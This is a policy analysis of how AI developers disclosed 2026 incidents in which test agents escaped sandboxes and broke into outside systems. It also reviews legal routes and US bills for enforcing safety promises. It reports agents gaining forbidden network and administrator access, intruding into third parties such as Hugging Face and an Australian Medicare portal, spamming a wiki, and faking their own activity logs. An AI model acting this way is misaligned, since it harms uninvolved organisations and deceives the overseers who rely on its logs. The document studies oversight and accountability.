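Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and has since resumed them. Its agents had broken out of test environments, so continuing with the same arrangements could have harmed more people unconnected to the tests.

This halt had a plausible safety reason and it ended, so it was quite different from dropping a promise that had become inconvenient. But a company could also cite safety to call off a test that might embarrass it, and for the first few weeks the two kinds of halt would look much the same. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if the company announced the halt at once, explained what it had to fix and named the condition for resuming.

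A halt in testing also removes a safeguard while it lasts. The 2023 commitments call for outside testing of major new releases. The halt would conflict with them if Anthropic released a major model before testing resumed and outsiders had not already tested that model for cyber risks. A developer can avoid this conflict by holding back new models until testing resumes, but that makes the halt much more expensive.

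The outside testers would probably notice a halt on the first day, because their work would stop. Everyone else would have to rely on the company to announce it, or on testers who are free to talk about it.

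## How quickly developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

The promises of 2023 and 2024 didn't cover incident reporting, so the best evidence on how quickly developers report incidents comes from 2026, when agents at several companies got into other organisations' systems. Five dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the affected organisation, when it told a government, and when the public found out.

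| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 10 September (same email) | 24 September by the Australian prime minister |
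| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Unknown, but weeks before 5 September | Unknown | Reported to the EU, date withheld | 4 September by outside researchers; 5 September by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July by Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August by Meta |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September by the press; Google confirmed around the 19th |
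| Anthropic: visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October by Anthropic |

New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting deadlines are useful for comparison, although neither clearly applied to any of these cases. Both run roughly from when the developer learns of the incident.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems. It didn't know whose agent it was. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The authorities therefore heard about the break-in from the victim, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

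According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July started an investigation, which pointed to OpenAI's own agents the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Both disclosures came within 72 hours of the alert, but the public one came ten days after the intrusion began.

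The date OpenAI discovered the problem comes from the company's own account. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026), and 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods ended before the alert, and the reviewers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated or fixed the problem.

OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported ten days later that more outside organisations were affected than OpenAI had first said. The full reports came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. This is a decent argument for a short early notice followed by updates, because Hugging Face would have spent another five weeks looking for its attacker if OpenAI had waited for the full reports.

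OpenAI had earlier warnings. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access. According to the technical report, a monitoring alert followed on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

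None of this would have started a deadline for reporting the Hugging Face break-in, which hadn't happened yet. A rule on near-misses might have been more useful. A 72-hour deadline running from 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the intrusion began, while a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after it ended. Even a timely report might not have prevented the break-in, because somebody would have had to read it and act on it, and it would have concerned OpenAI's own network.

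### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the dates. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found this during a retrospective review and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal.

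The notice came 83 days after the event. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spotted the activity in August, so it took between 29 and 40 days to report it. That is at least 26 days longer than the 72-hour yardstick and 14 days longer than the 15-day yardstick.

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs and many of the suspicious ones were probably harmless. But the agency could have done part of the checking itself. Its staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email and took the portal offline that evening, 15 September. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August, sparing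 it nearly four weeks in which anybody else could have used the same weakness.

OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay after 10 September. It had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about it on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute on 19 September. A reporting deadline achieves less if the developer doesn't know where to send the report, or if the recipient checks its inbox only once a day.

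The agency also had reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement", and staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce the breach first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 24 September. The two weeks between the email and the announcement are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was secretive. The weeks before the email are much better evidence, because the agency had no say in disclosure until then.

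More than half of the 83 days passed before OpenAI discovered the event. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that part of the delay. It also gives careless developers a slight advantage, because a company that doesn't review its logs won't find any incidents to report. The European code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents.

### Who spoke first

The developer gave the first public account in three of the seven cases, two of them Anthropic's. In the other four, the first account came from the victim, a head of government, outside researchers or the press.

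| Case | Discovery to first outside notice | Event to first public account |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 day | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 29 to 40 days | 97 days |
| German wiki | Unknown | About three months or more |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Unknown | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | About 111 to 141 days |
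| Visa applications | Unknown | Unknown |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google reflect the fact that only the month of the event is known. Google's figure runs to its confirmation.

OpenAI disclosed faster when someone else was already looking for the culprit. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, involved law enforcement and found traces that led back to OpenAI, so it might soon have named the company. The Australian agency hadn't noticed anything. This difference fits the link between surveillance and voluntary reporting in aviation. But the Hugging Face break-in was also far more serious, which could alone explain the faster disclosure, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

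In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents had posted thousands of messages on a dormant German website for software developers. Researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had noticed the activity on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits the discovery to the researchers, but also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company spoke publicly. Fortune reports that the researchers saw signs that employees had learned of the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI probably knew and chose not to disclose it.

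According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI explained that the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for a third party, while the wiki incident looked more like a research finding. The distinction is real, but OpenAI itself decided how to classify the wiki incident, and the website's owner might have disagreed.

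Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta's came 15 days after OpenAI's. Fortune reported that Anthropic's models had got into three organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. One company's disclosure may have prompted the others to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to admit what they already knew.

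The public evidence on Google is more limited. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed the incident only after a press report in September. Either Google knew by July and stayed silent while two rivals made similar disclosures, or it took more than two months to notice the incident.

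Developers were still slow to discover incidents in the autumn. Anthropic took at least roughly eight weeks to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, about as long as OpenAI took to find the Medicare event.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

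The deadlines are therefore shortest for the incidents that matter least to outsiders. A developer could disclose within two weeks that a model hid a mistake in a summary, yet take months to disclose a break-in at a government agency without violating the framework. A better design would set a short deadline for telling the affected organisation and a longer one for publishing an account.

OpenAI released six earlier cases alongside the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI took 38 to 114 days to publish them, and none would have met the 12-day target. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The six did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to the Australian agency six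 days earlier.

### Whether anyone had to report

California's reporting duty apparently didn't apply to the summer's cases. Jonathan Snow, an official at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or wiki cases either. The main reason is that nobody was injured, which seems to exclude the Medicare case too.

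KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that the law covers this kind of deception, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Cal OES evidently wasn't persuaded.

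If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report the Hugging Face break-in. It announced the break-in two weeks before that in a blog post, which doesn't count as a filing. No report to California on any of these cases is public, but the state keeps such reports confidential, so the lack of a public report is only weak evidence that nobody filed one.

European law comes closer to covering these incidents. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. For the Hugging Face incident, the deadline would have been 25 July. The Act may not cover a model still in testing, and OpenAI says that an internal research model did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI's first statement described the other model as "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6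 Sol was already released. There is no public confirmation that OpenAI filed a European report on this case.

The wiki incident is the only case with a confirmed filing. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as the Act requires. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file, because nobody has shown that the wiki activity caused measurable harm. The company may have reported it as a precaution.

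In Australia, the ministerial briefing rated the Medicare breach "low impact" and found no regulatory implications. The government's taskforce is considering whether the intrusion was a crime, a separate question from whether OpenAI reported it too late. Most of these cases would fit the definition of a control incident in the US agencies' guidance, but that guidance appeared only in October.

### The incidents nobody has disclosed

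The table contains only incidents that became public. In July KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no incidents. Within two months incidents at both companies had become public, and Google's had taken place in May, before the warning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar cases months late.

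OpenAI has the most entries, but this doesn't show that its agents misbehave most. It searched billions of past runs after July, and found the Medicare event only because of that search. A developer that hasn't done a similar search would have a shorter list and might look safer. Some discoveries also depend on outsiders. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

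The missing cases also distort the published delays, which leave out the slowest disclosures because those incidents aren't public yet. The problem is worst for recent months. An incident on 1 October that took 111 days to disclose, the low end of Google's range, would become public on 20 January 2027. Any October incident public by 4 December was disclosed within about nine weeks, so autumn disclosures will look faster than the summer's even if developers haven't improved. For the same reason, a short list of autumn cases doesn't show that agents have become better behaved.

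An outside evaluator with access to a developer's logs could estimate how many incidents remain unfound, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose Tarn's staff find 20 incidents in a year of logs, an evaluator searching separately finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The evaluator found half of the incidents Tarn knew about, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 30. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, leaving about five that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss incidents that an agent has hidden well.

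This would measure incidents that a developer has missed, not those it has found and kept secret. To measure the latter, outsiders need the developer's dated internal records, which they now have for part of the Medicare case. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry may eventually answer some of the other open questions.

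## How a voluntary promise can be enforced or replaced by a duty

A safety promise can have legal force even when it sets no penalty for breaking it. For example, a developer that misdescribes its testing to customers may break consumer law, and one that repeats its promise in a contract can be sued by the other party for breaking it. These legal routes exist in the United States, but each covers only some promises, and most of the precedents come from other industries. Members of Congress have also proposed turning parts of the voluntary system into law.

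### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a test the FTC has used since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Suppose Tarn advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has seen. If customers chose Tarn partly because of the testing, the FTC would have a fairly strong case. The case would be much weaker if Tarn had said only that it "aims to" use outside experts. The White House accord has the same weakness. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the big developers, points out that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout. If a signatory falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC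 could act on that announcement more easily than on the accord.

Only the FTC can enforce the Act, and a first violation normally leads to an order instead of a fine. That order can turn a company's later promises into duties. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid nothing at the time, but the settlement bound the company for 20 years, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

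The FTC's inquiry into AI companies became public on 30 September 2026. According to AI Central, it had been under way for weeks and covers how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed and contained the agent incidents. The agency planned to demand information and executives' testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Staying silent about an incident is deceptive only if the silence makes a customer's overall impression misleading, so much depends on what each company had said about its safeguards. The FTC could instead challenge poor containment under the ban on unfair practices, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh.

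The agency also planned to question METR, which had reviewed several of the incidents. Its answers could reveal facts that METR's agreements with developers kept out of its published reports. But developers may become more careful about what they show an evaluator if its staff might later have to testify.

State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and some states let individuals sue. The closest precedent for a safety pledge is probably a case against Nike, which also concerned a company's statements about its own conduct. In 1998 a California activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court decided in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the state's false-advertising law covers, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. The same case would be harder to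 bring today, because since 2004 a private plaintiff in California must have lost money or property.

### Suing over a contract

Courts generally enforce a promise as a contract if the parties agreed on reasonably definite terms, meant to be bound, and each gave something in return. Only the parties and anyone they intended the contract to benefit can sue to enforce it.

A public pledge is usually not enforceable as a contract. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' data to NASA for research despite a privacy policy on its website, and some of the passengers sued. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota held that the policy was a general statement and not a contract.

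Even a contract may not help the people it seems to protect. Walmart's contracts with foreign suppliers included a code of labour standards and gave Walmart the right to inspect factories. When the suppliers' workers sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that Walmart had not promised them that it would inspect. Similarly, if Tarn's contract let an evaluator examine its agents and the evaluator never did, a company that the agents broke into probably couldn't sue under that contract.

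Companies can, however, design a voluntary agreement to be enforceable. In 2013 a building full of clothing factories collapsed in Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100 people. Over 200 brands then chose to sign a safety agreement with trade unions that provided for binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases against brands they accused of failing to get factories repaired, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

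The White House accord has no counterparty like the unions. An AI version of the unions' agreement would need one with a reason to bring a case and the money to pursue it, such as a group of large customers. The Commerce Department's testing agreements do have a counterparty, but they are memoranda of understanding, which normally aren't binding.

### Losing a safe harbour

A safe harbour makes a promise enforceable indirectly. The developer keeps its protection only while it meets the conditions, and if somebody sues, it may have to prove that it met them.

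US copyright law protects internet providers from some claims over customers' piracy if the providers adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat offenders. Cox, an internet provider, had such a policy, but its staff often reconnected customers they had cut off, and a federal appeals court held in 2018 that Cox had lost its protection. Under a similar rule for AI, Tarn's protection would depend on following its safety framework as well as publishing it.

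As with leniency for cartels, the threat is only as strong as the liability that developers would otherwise face. Congress could increase that liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue AI agents' operators and developers over hacking incidents. If either passed, Congress could give participants something to lose by offering limited protection to developers that took part in testing and reported promptly.

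### Government purchasing

An agency can make safety testing a condition of buying a model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor owes up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties, if it knowingly makes a false statement that matters to the decision to pay. The Justice Department or a whistleblower acting on the government's behalf can sue. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.

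If Tarn certified that outsiders had tested a model when they hadn't, any engineer who knew the truth would have a financial reason to report it, so this route would not depend on officials noticing the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends building audits into public procurement, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence.

Purchasing conditions affect only developers that want to sell to the government. The government may also be reluctant to cut off a supplier whose model its agencies depend on, especially when few companies make comparable models.

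### Insurance terms

Insurers can require audits before they offer cover. They can also usually void a policy from the start if the customer gave materially false answers in its application. In 2022 Travelers sued to void a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to void it.

AI insurance is less developed. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention it, so insurers don't price it or see it clearly. Some have begun to exclude it. The paper recommends that underwriters consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, use test results to set prices, and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. These reports would give insurers a source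 of information about incidents besides developers' announcements.

Insurance may put less pressure on the largest developers than on the businesses that use their models. Three companies provide the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. The paper therefore advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by upstream model providers' failures. This is sensible for the insurers, but it removes much of their reason to check on those providers. Covering the worst disasters would take special arrangements, possibly including government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the market's growth, though the paper covers the obstacles fairly openly.

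### Publishing who takes part

Publishing a list of participants requires no legal test, and anyone can act on the list. Customers can choose another supplier, and journalists can ask why a company is missing. In April 2019 the administrators of Britain's Prompt Payment Code, a voluntary promise to pay suppliers on time, publicly suspended or removed 17 companies that had been paying late.

The administrators could do this because they could check the promise against the payment times that large British companies had to publish. A list of AI developers that submit models for testing would show only who had joined. Tarn could be removed for giving testers two days instead of 30 only if somebody knew about it and was free to disclose it.

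### Levels of assurance

Most of these tools need reliable evidence that a developer did what it promised. Brundage and colleagues propose getting it from auditors with deep access to non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

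The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches best practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier models. AAL-2 is the near-term goal it sets for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and take a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

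The levels would make public claims more precise. Tarn can now call both two days of testing and six months inside its offices "independent evaluation". METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier evaluations were, though nobody has formally graded it. The proposal would also make audit results expire when their assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model, so that Tarn could not keep advertising a clean audit of a system it no longer runs.

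### Choosing and dismissing the auditor

Brundage and colleagues are concerned that developers can choose and dismiss their own auditors. They want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They model this on the board that has overseen US company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

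These measures would make it harder for a developer to find a lenient auditor, but the developer could still dismiss a strict one. Suppose an AAL-2 auditor tells Tarn in 2027 that its monitoring is poor, and in 2028 Tarn hires a different firm for an AAL-1 audit. Outsiders would see the lower level but not the reason for it. Accreditation wouldn't help, because both firms could be competent and honest even if one asked harder questions.

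US company law has a partial remedy that AI schemes could copy. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose the change within four business days and describe any significant recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor then states publicly whether that description is right. A committee of independent directors, not the management, hires and fires the auditor. The accord already calls for signatories to set up a board committee, so it could add both rules without a new institution.

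Having a body other than the developer assign auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would go further. But developers would then find it harder to remove an auditor that was incompetent or leaked secrets, so the assigning body would need a complaints procedure.

The paper's safe harbours would mainly protect auditors and researchers, not developers. Brundage and colleagues want them to cover good-faith work only if the auditor follows established best practices, and to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. With that protection, an auditor could publish an unwelcome finding with less fear of a lawsuit. Tarn could still decline to renew the auditor's contract, so safe harbours work best together with rules on dismissal.

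Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. They may therefore underestimate what audits cost developers, though this interest doesn't make their proposals wrong.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. It would add duties for "large" developers, which over the previous three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

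The bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The list of incidents resembles California's, except that theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model would count even if nobody got hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face break-in would be much more likely to qualify than it was in California.

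A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each further day would count as another violation. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI's report on the Medicare portal break-in would have been about 26 days late. If the break-in counted as a loss of control, the maximum penalty would have been around $26 million, compared with $1 million in California. The penalties would apply to frontier developers of every size. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations.

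Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following it. They couldn't tie the auditor's pay to the result or have a financial interest in the audit firm. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the department would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so Tarn couldn't suppress a bad one.

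The bill doesn't restrict a developer's right to dismiss its auditor or verifier. It gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it also makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would keep its immunity, whereas Brundage and colleagues would make protection depend on following good practice.

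The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary view that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a full finding, the secretary could suspend it for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Such orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

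The bill wouldn't require a developer to give the government a model before releasing it, so pre-release testing by the government would stay voluntary. It would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods allowed a company to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the department couldn't extend the law to cover it.

### The gap before federal duties begin

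The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It is slightly unclear whether "new" spares existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors very probably intend the bill to cover them.

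The bill sets no delay for its ban on state rules, but it delays most of the federal duties. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its rules that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a way to report incidents, so for up to six months developers might not have to report incidents under either system. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework. The verifiers' work could start much later, because that duty begins a year after the department first licenses an organisation that can take on a client.

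The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, it also asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their replacements were ready, which would be an easy change.

### Trahan's revision

The main objection has been to overriding state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the draft's limits on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill would override fewer kinds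 of state law.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as "floor preemption", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

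Under a floor, courts would have to decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's law has the same 72-hour deadline as the July bill, but it defines an incident more narrowly and has lower penalties. Another state could combine a shorter deadline with a narrower definition. It is unclear from the published accounts whether courts should compare whole laws or single provisions.

### Three other proposals

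The American AI Security Act is the only one of these proposals that would require a government review before each covered release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

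If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If Tarn submitted a model on 1 April and the NSA used its extension, Tarn could release the model after 31 May even if testing was unfinished. This would protect developers from an agency that never decides, but it would also allow untested models to be released if several companies submitted theirs in the same month and the agency couldn't keep up. The bill would work only if Congress also paid for enough testers.

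Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test models for serious risks and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. An evaluator that found certain imminent dangers would have 72 hours to notify the department. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

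Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue an order first, and courts would mostly review it later. Anthropic's draft is slower but better protects developers against a politically motivated order. The power in the draft depends on foreseeable risk rather than past damage, so it could be useful even though, as Baker Botts points out, no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale.

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that is not yet a bill. Under it, MeriTalk reports, NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing covered models. Government and independent experts would test continuously. Developers would have to report incidents such as loss of control over an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard.

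| Proposal | Who it would bind | When | Incident reports | Sanction | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger ones | Reporting channel within 180 days of enactment; framework and yearly audit after a year | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
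| Trahan's revision | No reported change | No reported change | Wider than in July | No reported change | Stricter ones survive |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered models, which regulations would define | Before first release and after substantial changes | None reported | Release generally waits for compliance; no fine reported | No effect reported |
| Anthropic's draft | In its June framework, developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | No date reported | Major incidents; no deadline reported | Court order against a model; no fine reported | Overrides some on the same three subjects |
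| Cantwell's framework | Developers of AI capable of catastrophic harm | Audit before release | Material incidents; no fixed deadline reported | None reported | No effect reported |

None of these can pass quickly. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. That Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills there need in practice, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

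### Should testing be compulsory?

Speed is the strongest objection to a review that delays a release. Sixty days is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. But under the American AI Security Act, a developer could keep training its next model during the review. If all its American competitors faced the same wait, it would lose revenue but not necessarily fall behind them. The delay would matter more for small updates, and much would depend on how regulators defined a "substantial" modification.

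A duty to test would be harder to impose on Chinese developers. The FRONTIER Act's definition could cover a foreign company that does business in the United States, but American officials would find it difficult to fine one that only put a model online for anyone to download. A strict law could therefore delay American models while Chinese ones remained available. Gottheimer's separate bill would keep Chinese open models off government devices, but it wouldn't affect private users. A two-month wait would be tolerable if American developers were a year ahead, but if they were only two months ahead, a competitor with no duty to test could take the market. Cantwell wants common safety standards with allies and an emergency channel to China.

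Developers also worry that a compulsory review would bring every covered model to a single agency, making it an attractive target for spies. But the leading developers already give the Commerce Department unreleased models, so the added risk for them may be modest. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. That is plausible for classified cyber techniques, but less so for judging whether a company's monitoring works. Audits on the developer's premises are a reasonable alternative for checking monitoring, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying and note-taking during the yearly audit.

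Critics of regulation add that it favours companies that are already large. AI Central argues that the accord's four commitments describe teams and committees the signatories already have, and that if Congress turned the commitments into law, smaller competitors and developers of open models would have to build the same things from nothing. AI Central goes too far in suggesting that all six signatories had been demanding binding rules, since Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had opposed a regulator. But a company may support a rule because it will cost its rivals more. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

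The bill's sponsors answer that it leaves small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. This answer is convincing for start-ups, because most of the expensive duties begin only after $1 billion of spending. It is less convincing for a company just above that line, which would need the same yearly audit as a rival ten times its size.

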